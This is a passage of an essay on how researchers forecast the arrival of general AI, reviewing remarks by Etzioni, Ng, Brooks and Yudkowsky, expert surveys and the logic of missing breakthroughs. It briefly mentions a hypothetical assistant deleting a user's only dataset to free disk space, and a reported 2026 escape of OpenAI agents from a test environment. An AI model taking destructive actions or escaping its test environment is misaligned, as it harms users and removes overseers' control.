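Some remarks that circulate as predictions of a long wait for general AI were about whether machines would develop wills of their own. A May 2015 blog post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, collected several in response to Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us", though he worried about trading algorithms crashing the economy. Etzioni objected that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy". Neither remark includes a date, and Etzioni's point, if it is right, applies to a machine built in any year.

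Etzioni (2017) explained the distinction between intelligence and autonomy at more length in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, using a two-by-two table. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo was the reverse, because it could choose its next move but couldn't decide to play a different game. A computer virus isn't intelligent, but it is dangerous because it copies itself from machine to machine. He argued that people should fear a weapon's ability to decide to kill with no human involved, and that more intelligence might help it to spare civilians.

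Etzioni's distinction is a good one, but another of his examples shows why it is less reassuring than he hoped. He asked the audience to imagine telling a laptop's assistant to reduce the space in use on the hard drive. The assistant deletes a funding proposal and the only copy of a dataset that took years to assemble. Etzioni blamed the lack of common sense, which he said no machine had even a modicum of, while Russell would have blamed the fixed objective. Under either explanation, a machine with no will of its own can do this kind of harm if it has the power to act and its instructions leave something out.

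Etzioni thought general AI was not close because generality was "surprisingly elusive." His institute was building Aristo, a program that took school science tests. When Reese (2017), in *Voices in AI*, asked him whether scaling it up would eventually produce general AI, he said no. At that point Aristo scored close to 80 percent on multiple-choice questions without diagrams for ten-year-olds, and about 60 percent on all the questions, which he called a D. He also called it brittle, because changing the wording slightly could turn a right answer into a wrong one. And researchers had become so good at picking a task, collecting training examples and building a model for it that they could infer little about the next task from success on one. A program might learn to answer questions about social situations, he said, and still struggle to read a poem or tell a joke.

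By the end of 2023 he had changed his mind about part of this. He told GeekWire's podcast that AI used to be narrow and that each new application meant starting from scratch. He said, "What's really surprised us is the emergence of general tools." The lack of generality had been his main argument six years earlier.

Etzioni's complaint about brittleness has held up better. In early 2026 he told an audience near Seattle that an AI agent might save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said, and he thought it was "still a ways off", another phrase too vague to test. He also disagreed with Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, who had said that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species. According to GeekWire, Etzioni called the systems "power tools, but still tools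 working on our behalf." Their views had diverged since 2016, when both said that general AI was a long way off.

Companies now want to sell autonomous software, and Etzioni himself co-founded Vercept, whose agent looks at a user's screen, finds the right buttons and carries out the task. He could still say that people decide, and should decide, how much freedom to give such software. In October 2026 he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns about the dangers of AI. They disagreed over whether the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment that summer was due to rogue AI or human error. But Etzioni (2026) reports in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* that they agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that corporate self-regulation won't work.

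Etzioni has also become firmer about jobs. In the 2017 lecture he called AI's effect on employment a serious question that he couldn't necessarily answer. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026), he agrees with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net.

### Why they said it

Speakers most often said they wanted to correct hype. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2017, Giannandrea complained of a "huge amount of unwarranted hype around AI right now". He called the leap to superhuman intelligence and its ethical problems "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" (Fortune, 2017). He gave no date but said existing systems were "not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child", according to IBTimes UK's *Google's head of artificial intelligence is not concerned*.

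He also wanted people to look at an existing harm. He said in MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots* that the real safety question was that "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased." Etzioni stressed the benefits that fear might delay. In the Stevens lecture he cited more than 30,000 road deaths a year in the United States, many of which better technology could prevent, and quoted a colleague, Eric Horvitz, who liked to say that the absence of AI was already killing people. Dafoe and Russell thought this argument was nonsense. They wrote that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down isn't overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity.

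A less flattering explanation is that companies hoped to avoid regulation. Zuckerberg's remarks in the 2017 broadcast give this some support. He said that he found arguments for slowing down AI "really questionable", and that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars (eTeknix's *Musk*). His company stood to lose from a slowdown. But he also said that people need to be careful about what they build and how it will be used, as The Next Web (2017) reported, and he may have believed everything he said.

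The explanation fits Etzioni badly. He ran a non-profit institute, and in September 2017 he published an article in The New York Times proposing rules for AI. He wanted every system to have an off switch that nothing could override, and to disclose that it was not a person. Owners and manufacturers would be legally responsible for what their machines did. He opposed a moratorium because China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and he wanted governments to regulate applications and leave research alone. That would have spared laboratories like his own, but his proposals still amounted to more regulation than AI companies faced at the time.

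Protecting the field's reputation is the more plausible of the unflattering motives. Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover* quotes a Bloomberg report that Musk's warnings irritated researchers at Google and Facebook. Some people asked whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards, and LeCun said in 2015, "Most of these people are not themselves A.I. researchers". Insiders also faced some pressure. Davison introduced his short timeline by saying that he risked "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If he was right, public statements from these years make the profession look more confident than it was. But Russell had a side in the argument and did not name any of the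 people he described.

People with the same employer made opposite forecasts, so motives are a poor guide to who was right. Kurzweil worked at Google while Giannandrea ran its search division, and Google owned DeepMind when Suleyman said general AI was at least a couple of decades away.

By 2025 the accusation was directed at leaders who said AGI might be near. Sam Altman of OpenAI was writing that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that it "could come as early as 2026". Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin. Hanna and Bender went further, calling AGI a vague term that helps technology magnates collect investment and public money while avoiding accountability. Amodei's wording is as safe as Giannandrea's was, because he said only "could" and will not have been wrong if 2026 ends without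 general AI.

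## What surveys of researchers showed

Russell's claim that senior colleagues were more worried in private than in public is hard to check directly, but anonymous surveys come close. The public doubters' views on when general AI would arrive were roughly in line with the typical survey answer. Their colleagues were more divided about the danger than people like Ng and Etzioni suggested. The answers also depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

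### Etzioni's poll of distinguished researchers

Etzioni ran his poll because he distrusted an earlier one, which Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance of it by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Bostrom cited polls like this one in *Superintelligence*.

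Criticism of the survey's sample was fair. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who choose to work on general AI probably think it is feasible. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The blog Slate Star Codex gives that group's median estimate as 2050, ten years later than the full sample's.

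In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. The AAAI quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, records 80 replies, a 41 percent response rate. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years". Six people (7.5 percent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) chose never. Hinton and Brooks were among those who replied.

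Etzioni presented his poll as evidence that few experts "believe AI is a threat to humanity". Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that he hadn't asked about threats, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the respondents in Bostrom's most-cited group had seen at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Russell, one of the best-known experts worried about AI, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni was counting his answer as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom would have fitted the same category, since he had written that the medians in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates.

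Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two polls agreed. More than half of Bostrom's most-cited group gave human-level AI less than a 50 percent chance of arriving within 25 years, so one would expect most of Etzioni's fellows to put superintelligence, which is harder to achieve, more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

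Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three of them agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He did not address the point about Russell's answer.

Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument, but the poll was still useful. It reached eminent researchers whom Müller and Bostrom's survey had mostly missed, and the fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive by March 2026. Its main weakness, which the phrase "decades away" shares, was that it did not record how likely each fellow thought an earlier arrival was.

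### One event, two dates

A much better survey followed within weeks, in May and June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The invitation did not mention the topic, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Those who did not reply had been in the field longer and had more citations on average, but among those who did, neither seniority nor citations predicted when someone expected human-level AI.

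The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they estimated 122 years, or 2138. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the date for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks.

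Answers also depended on how the survey asked for a probability. Half the respondents were given a probability and asked for a number of years, and the other half were given a number of years and asked for a probability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the first group put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 40 years away, while the second group's median estimate of the chance within 40 years was 30 percent. Combined with the difference between asking about tasks and asking about jobs, the effect could be very large. The median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all jobs.

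Nobody knows why respondents gave such late dates when asked the jobs question. Before answering, they had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then whichever job they expected to last longest. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Of the four jobs, they gave the latest date to their own, AI research. Slate Star Codex suggested that they knew its difficulties from daily experience, whereas writing a bestseller looked simple to outsiders.

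These results weaken any claim to know when "the experts" expected human-level AI. Researchers' answers could be accurately reported as 45 years or as 122. Individuals also disagreed widely. Some were almost certain that human-level AI would exist by 2035, while others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100. Even so, more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America.

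The public doubters' view that general AI was decades away was common among the researchers surveyed, but being sure of it was less common, since the combined forecast gave a one in ten chance by 2025. When researchers described what outsiders most often misunderstood about AI, 13 of the 74 who answered said that people underestimated the distance to general AI, and only two said that people overestimated it.

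Respondents partly agreed with Ng about the danger. After reading Russell's argument about capable machines with the wrong objective, 70 percent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's word "phantom". But 63 percent shared his practical conclusion that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Even so, 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, while 12 percent wanted less. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

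### Experts and the public

Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, suspected that specialists outside the general AI community would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's sample. In January and February 2017 he repeated their question, with their easier definition, to authors from two major AI conferences and to robotics researchers. He received 200 replies from the first group and 101 from the second, and compared them with answers from 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics.

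The AI experts gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2061, the roboticists by 2065 and the readers by 2039. For a 90 percent chance, the medians were 2109 for the AI experts, 2118 for the roboticists and 2060 for the readers. The two expert figures are shaky because the last dated option on the form was 2100. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt to automation than the public feared.

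His readers had followed a link from an article about a program beating top poker players, so they were likely to be more impressed by AI than a random sample of the public. But GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a small American poll of paid online workers, from July 2017, that also produced earlier dates than the experts gave. So the doubters were probably right that laypeople expected general AI sooner than specialists did, though that doesn't show whether the specialists' forecasts were more accurate.

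It is odd that Walsh's experts and Grace's respondents both gave 2061, because Walsh's question set a far lower bar. Walsh asked about AI doing most professions as well as a typical person, while Grace asked about AI doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. Either the two groups differed in a way that happened to cancel this out, or respondents paid little attention to the definition and answered a vaguer question about when AI would be "as good as us".

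Survey results also depend on who responds. Brooks reports in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that 37 percent of those polled at a 2018 conference on human-level AI expected it within five to ten years. None of the AAAI fellows Etzioni surveyed had expected superintelligence that soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that even ordinary surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists, because people who doubt a field's potential are less likely to join it.

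### Ford's average of 2099

Five of Ford's 23 interviewees declined to name a year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. The other 18 said 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188 and 2200. Thirteen of the 18 answers are a multiple of ten years after 2018, which suggests that few people had worked out their answers in detail.

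Ford reported that the mean of the 18 guesses was 2099, and noted that this was late compared with other surveys. Brooks, who guessed 2200 because he thought far more research remained than his colleagues did, later wrote that he might have skewed the average a little and wished he had said 2300. Without his guess, the mean would have been about 2093. An answer of 2300 would have moved it to about 2105, and an answer of 3000 to 2144. Neither answer would have changed the median, which was 2093.

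A few very late guesses can raise the mean of predicted dates a lot, because nobody can guess a year before the present but there is no limit on how late a guess can be. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about when AI might have experiences of its own, AI researchers and the American public had the same median date, 2050, but the mean was 2101 for researchers and 2179 for the public.

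An average date leaves out people who answer "never", because that answer has no year. MIT IDE's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* (2017) reports a poll with 140 responses, in which the mean date for computers to use most of America's energy was 2030. Forty people answered "later/never" and were counted separately, so they did not affect the mean. Averaging the answers from Etzioni's fellows would likewise have left out the quarter who said "never", and the result would have been earlier than the group's real opinion.

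A mean date also doesn't show the chance of early arrival, which matters most for deciding whether to prepare. Suppose one expert sees an even chance of general AI by 2030 and another an even chance by 2170. The mean of their dates is 2100, but the first expert's estimate alone makes their average probability for 2030 at least 25 percent. Four of the 18 people on Ford's list put the even-chance date for human-level AI at 2040 or earlier, so the group's average probability for 2040 was at least 4 × 0.5 ÷ 18, or 11 percent, however late the others' dates were. Ford left this out when he summarized the group as seeing general AI at least 50 years away and perhaps 100 or more.

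Grace, Salvatier and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging probabilities. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rose over time, then took the mean of all the curves at each year. Their estimate, 2061, is the year when that mean reaches 50 percent.

### How the dates have moved

Researchers' forecasts barely moved for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a late 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, gave 2060 for an even chance of machines doing every or almost every human task. A 2022 survey gave the same year. The large change came in a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date for all tasks had moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022. The date for all jobs moved from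 2164 to 2116, so the strange gap between the two questions remained. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus shifted even more. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast there for the first general AI was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025.

The most recent figures come from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, surveyed in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts'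 median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median forecast from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, was 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that AGI comes this century, which a broad panel of experts gave an 80 percent chance. For an overall chance of 50 percent, the probability under that assumption has to reach 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The panel's even-chance year is therefore roughly 2057, though this is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. That is close to the 2016 survey's date of 2061, even after a decade of rapid progress and with a definition that leaves out physical work. The view that AGI is decades away is still common among experts in 2026.

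But the same panel has underestimated the pace of nearer events. It forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

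Experts also now expect AI to progress sooner than the public does, the reverse of what Walsh's poll found. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks, the institute's experts said 2030 and its public panel said 2037. Worry has become more common among researchers too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

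### How the milestone forecasts turned out

It is too early to check the 2061 forecast, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. Respondents expected 20 of them to be feasible within ten years. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it in under a year if it tried.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the survey's forecasts in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 milestones by then and judged that 10 had happened, though he thought anything from 7 to 15 was defensible. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For example, the researchers had given winning the World Series of Poker a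 90 percent chance, and it happened, so that forecast scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Lower scores are better, and the researchers' overall score was 0.21, compared with the 0.25 they would have got by always forecasting 50 percent.

That score is only modestly better than saying 50 percent every time, although Levermore's habit of rounding probabilities down probably made the researchers look less accurate than they were. Their score would have worsened to 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. As of early 2023, then, they had been neither too cautious nor too bold overall, but they had expected progress too late in text and code and too early in games and robots.

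| Milestone | Even chance by, according to the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write simple Python code from a description and examples | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
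| Explain its own moves in a game to a layperson | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. For instance, Levermore marked the high-school history essay as not yet feasible three months after ChatGPT came out. Researchers seem to have become less confident about the milestones for a while. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared predictions for 18 milestones with the 2016 answers and found that 15 had moved later by 2022 and 2023. The survey form may partly explain this, because it asked for a future date even for tasks that AI could arguably do already.

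The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take 43 years to produce publishable mathematical research, longer than to write a bestselling novel. They were almost as cautious in December 2024, when more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The 2016 forecast was about thirty years too late, even if one can quibble over whether the machines work "autonomously", as its wording required.

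Levermore had warned that accuracy about the next few years might not carry over to longer forecasts, and in mathematics it didn't. That is a reason to distrust the 2061 forecast for general AI, which came from the same people and the same method, but it doesn't mean the true date must be earlier. General AI as the survey defined it must also be able to fold laundry, and the researchers were too optimistic about that.

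## The argument from having no known path

Survey answers give dates without reasons. Several doubters who explained why they expected a long wait said nobody knew how to build general AI. That was close to true in 2017, but it is much harder to infer from it when general AI would arrive.

### What Ng, Brooks and Jordan said

In March 2017 Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that "there is no clear path to how AI can become sentient". Sentience means having experiences, such as pain, and a machine could perhaps do every job without having any, so taken literally the remark isn't about general AI. But Ng had earlier made a similar point about ability, when he told Fusion that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

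On 1 January 2018, Brooks wrote on his blog that the field was "less than 1% of the way" to human-level intelligence and physical skill, with "no real intellectual ideas yet on how to get to 5%". He immediately added that he had made up the percentages and might have inflated them by a factor of ten or more.

Even an exact percentage wouldn't be enough to predict a date, because the date also depends on the rate of progress. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so on Brooks's figure the first 1 percent took about sixty years. At a constant rate, reaching 100 percent would take 6,000 years in total. If the percentage doubled every ten years instead, going from 1 to 100 would take between six and seven doublings, or about 66 years. If it doubled every five years, it would take about 33 years.

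Brooks also expected a long wait because he judged new technologies in general by how much of the work engineers had already done. He considered electric cars easy, because most of an electric car is the same as an ordinary car. If nobody had shown a technology working even in a laboratory, he considered it "a long, long way off", even if physics allowed it.

Michael Jordan, a professor of computer science and statistics at Berkeley, published an essay subtitled "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". The Language Log blog post *All problems are not solved* dates it to 19 April 2018. A journal republished it as *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), with eleven commentaries, including one by Brooks. The revolution Jordan had in mind was a new engineering discipline for building systems that use data to make decisions about people, much as civil engineering grew up around bridges and buildings. He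 thought that imitating human intelligence was still very far off, though he gave no date, and that the goal got too much attention.

### From no route to a late date

The full argument is that nobody can describe a route to general AI, so it must depend on several things that nobody has invented yet, and that because such inventions come slowly, general AI is a long way off.

Some people who worried about AI also accepted that nobody could describe a route to general AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) wrote that it needed conceptual breakthroughs in understanding language, making decisions over long periods and using accumulated knowledge to learn more. He thought it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough.

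The inference that several inventions are missing is shaky. Someone who can't see a route may lack ten ideas, one, or none, since existing methods might work with enough spending. Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that make use of more computing power win in the long run. If he was right, part of the route might need money more than ideas.

The claim that invention is slow is a generalisation from history, and the historical record is mixed. Russell called the breakthroughs "inherently unpredictable" and quoted a 1977 interview in which McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In the same interview, McCarthy gave an estimate of five to 500 years. The range is so wide because nobody can predict when such breakthroughs will come.

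Hinton accepted that there was no known route to general AI but drew no conclusion about the date. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes him as refusing to predict more than five years ahead, because he didn't think people could see much further than that. The same page includes Ng's "hundreds of years" and a forecast from Legg, who gave 2025 as the most likely year for general AI and 2028 as the average, with a long tail of later dates.

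The computer scientist and writer Jaron Lanier made a similar point against optimists in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). He called it absurd for people to expect accelerating progress to explain the brain soon when they didn't know how far they had to go. A commenter on the Language Log post remembered the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus making much the same joke to a class in the early 1970s, in which a researcher puts one brick on top of another, notes that the stack has doubled in height, and expects to reach the moon shortly. These are good reasons to distrust a confident early date, but people who don't know how far away general AI is can't be confident that it is far away, either.

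### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest reply in October 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley put groups of three students in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In variations, students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

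Yudkowsky's explanation was that people fear looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. He predicted that general AI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute every sign of it until it arrived.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also disputes the step from "no known path" to "far off". He had noticed that heads of AI laboratories who wrote that general AI was decades away tended to give three reasons: they didn't know how to build it with current tools, current results took painful effort, and current systems still lacked common sense. He replied that an expert can think "I don't see how to do the thing" both fifty years and two years before an invention, so that thought is a poor guide to the date.

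He thought the difficulty of current work was a poor guide too, because tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. He added that experts at the frontier will always find their work hard, because they are paid to do the hard parts.

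Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the well-known researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that programs, which were then scoring between 50 and 60 percent on Winograd schemas, would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Winograd schemas are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the program must work out what "it" refers to. Programs reached about 70 percent within months and 90 percent by the end of 2019, shortly after the two years had passed.

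Yudkowsky took the silence as evidence that the panel had no model of future progress behind its long timelines. That is a fair suspicion, but the silence doesn't prove it. It can be easier to forecast that a large project will take decades than to say which small parts will be finished by a given month. Hassabis's presence in the room may also have discouraged answers, since by Yudkowsky's own account everyone knew that DeepMind might go and do whatever the panel named.

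### Wright, Fermi, Rutherford and fusion

Yudkowsky's historical cases are less clear-cut than they look in his essay. Wilbur Wright did say that he had told his brother in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", and they flew two years later. But *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the line to a speech Wright gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a medal. He was telling a story at his own expense seven years later, after he had succeeded, and he may have embellished it.

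Yudkowsky's other example is the physicist Enrico Fermi. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. Three years later Fermi built a reactor that sustained one. The 90 percent probably comes from a conversation retold in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It. Fermi's first reaction to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him, he said "10 percent".

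A forecaster who gives many things a 10 percent chance should see one in ten of them happen, so Fermi's 10 percent estimate hardly counts as a blunder. He also had a specific reason for doubt. He thought a splitting uranium nucleus probably wouldn't release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going, and physicists could measure that. In 2017 nobody could name a comparable measurement that would settle whether general AI was feasible soon. Yudkowsky recalled that Fermi was still saying "fifty years" in 1940, which would be a much better example of a blunder, but he admitted that he had lost the citation.

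Russell preferred the example of atomic energy, which Rutherford dismissed as "moonshine" a day before Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), he used it to answer people who say of general AI, "It'll never happen". He had also used it against Brooks in a 2014 exchange that followed Lanier's essay, writing that the crucial idea may come hours after an authority's dismissal, not centuries after, as Brooks suggested.

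When Szilard had the idea, though, he didn't know which element would work. Physicists didn't discover that uranium splits until the end of 1938, and Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, counts nine years from "moonshine" to the reactor, which is the better figure to compare with a forecast of when a working machine will exist. Rutherford had also hedged. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he said he was speaking of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge, so his claim was true when he said it. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* describes Szilard's idea as the product of a rich exchange between disciplines. The case still counts against concluding from present ignorance that something won't happen for a century.

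A more serious objection is that people pick these stories because they are striking. They remember Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away because he was wrong so quickly. They don't quote the many people who must have made the same prediction in 1850 and been right.

Brooks's own favourite case, fusion power, supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers have worked on fusion reactors since the 1950s. They know that fusion works because it powers the stars, and engineers exploded the first full-scale fusion bomb in 1952. Yet in 2018 Brooks doubted that many people would believe any predicted date for practical fusion power. With a clear goal and well-understood physics, fusion had more of a known path than general AI, but it still took longer than its supporters hoped. Early AI forecasts were also too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders,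 predicted in 1957 that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

Settling the matter would require listing all the technologies that experts once couldn't see how to build and counting how many arrived within ten years. Yudkowsky, Russell and Brooks offered no such count. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that people had said powered flight was decades away when it still was. He needed only the weaker claim that experts often say this both when a technology is decades away and when it is close.

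Suppose, to use invented numbers, that experts say "I don't see how" 95 percent of the time when an invention is fifty years off, and 60 percent of the time when it is five years off. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing the experts say this lowers the chance that the invention is five years off from 50 percent to 60 ÷ (60 + 95), or about 39 percent. So their not seeing a path is only weak evidence for a long wait. Sarah Constantin, who expected general AI later than Yudkowsky did, similarly complained in the comments under his essay that he wasn't being probabilistic enough.

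### How many breakthroughs are missing?

The no-path argument depends heavily on the number of missing inventions, which is its weakest point. Suppose that AI gets one major breakthrough per decade on average, and that breakthroughs arrive at random. In any ten years, the chance of no breakthrough is then 36.8 percent, and the chance of exactly one is the same. The chance of two is 18.4 percent and of three 6.1 percent, which leaves about a 2 percent chance of four or more.

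| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 years | 63% | 86% |
| Two | 20 years | 26% | 59% |
| Four | 40 years | 2% | 14% |
| Probably four (80%), possibly one (20%) | 34 years | 14% | 29% |

Someone who is certain that four breakthroughs are missing expects to wait 40 years on average, while someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that one would be enough instead of four expects to wait 34. Both would say "decades away" in an interview, but the second person should think general AI is about seven times as likely within ten years because of that doubt about the number. Someone who cannot describe the path to general AI should be at least that unsure how many breakthroughs it needs.

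The number of missing breakthroughs is uncertain, so general AI could also come later. At one breakthrough per decade, ten would take a century on average, and Ng's "hundreds of years" would require twenty or more. The pace is just as uncertain. Russell thought the money and talent pouring into AI made it reasonable to expect fundamental advances to continue. If this investment doubled the rate to one every five years, the chance of getting four breakthroughs within twenty years would rise from 14 percent to 57 percent.

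The same mathematics makes Wright's mistake look less serious. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need twenty more on average, and the commenter saw nothing wrong with this. Likewise, if inventions arrive at random after an average wait of fifty years, there is a 4 percent chance of success within two. Wright may have had a sensible average in mind and been lucky. His mistake was to state it as though flight couldn't come sooner.

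### Was a path already in view in 2017?

Whether anyone could see a path to general AI depends on how clear the path must be. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) proposes a demanding standard, based on the development of nuclear weapons. By 1942 physicists had made the main theoretical breakthroughs and could state the remaining questions well enough for a huge engineering project to work on them. The paper calls this position a "runway". AI had no runway in 2017, because no laboratory could have given a government a list of the remaining problems and a budget for solving them.

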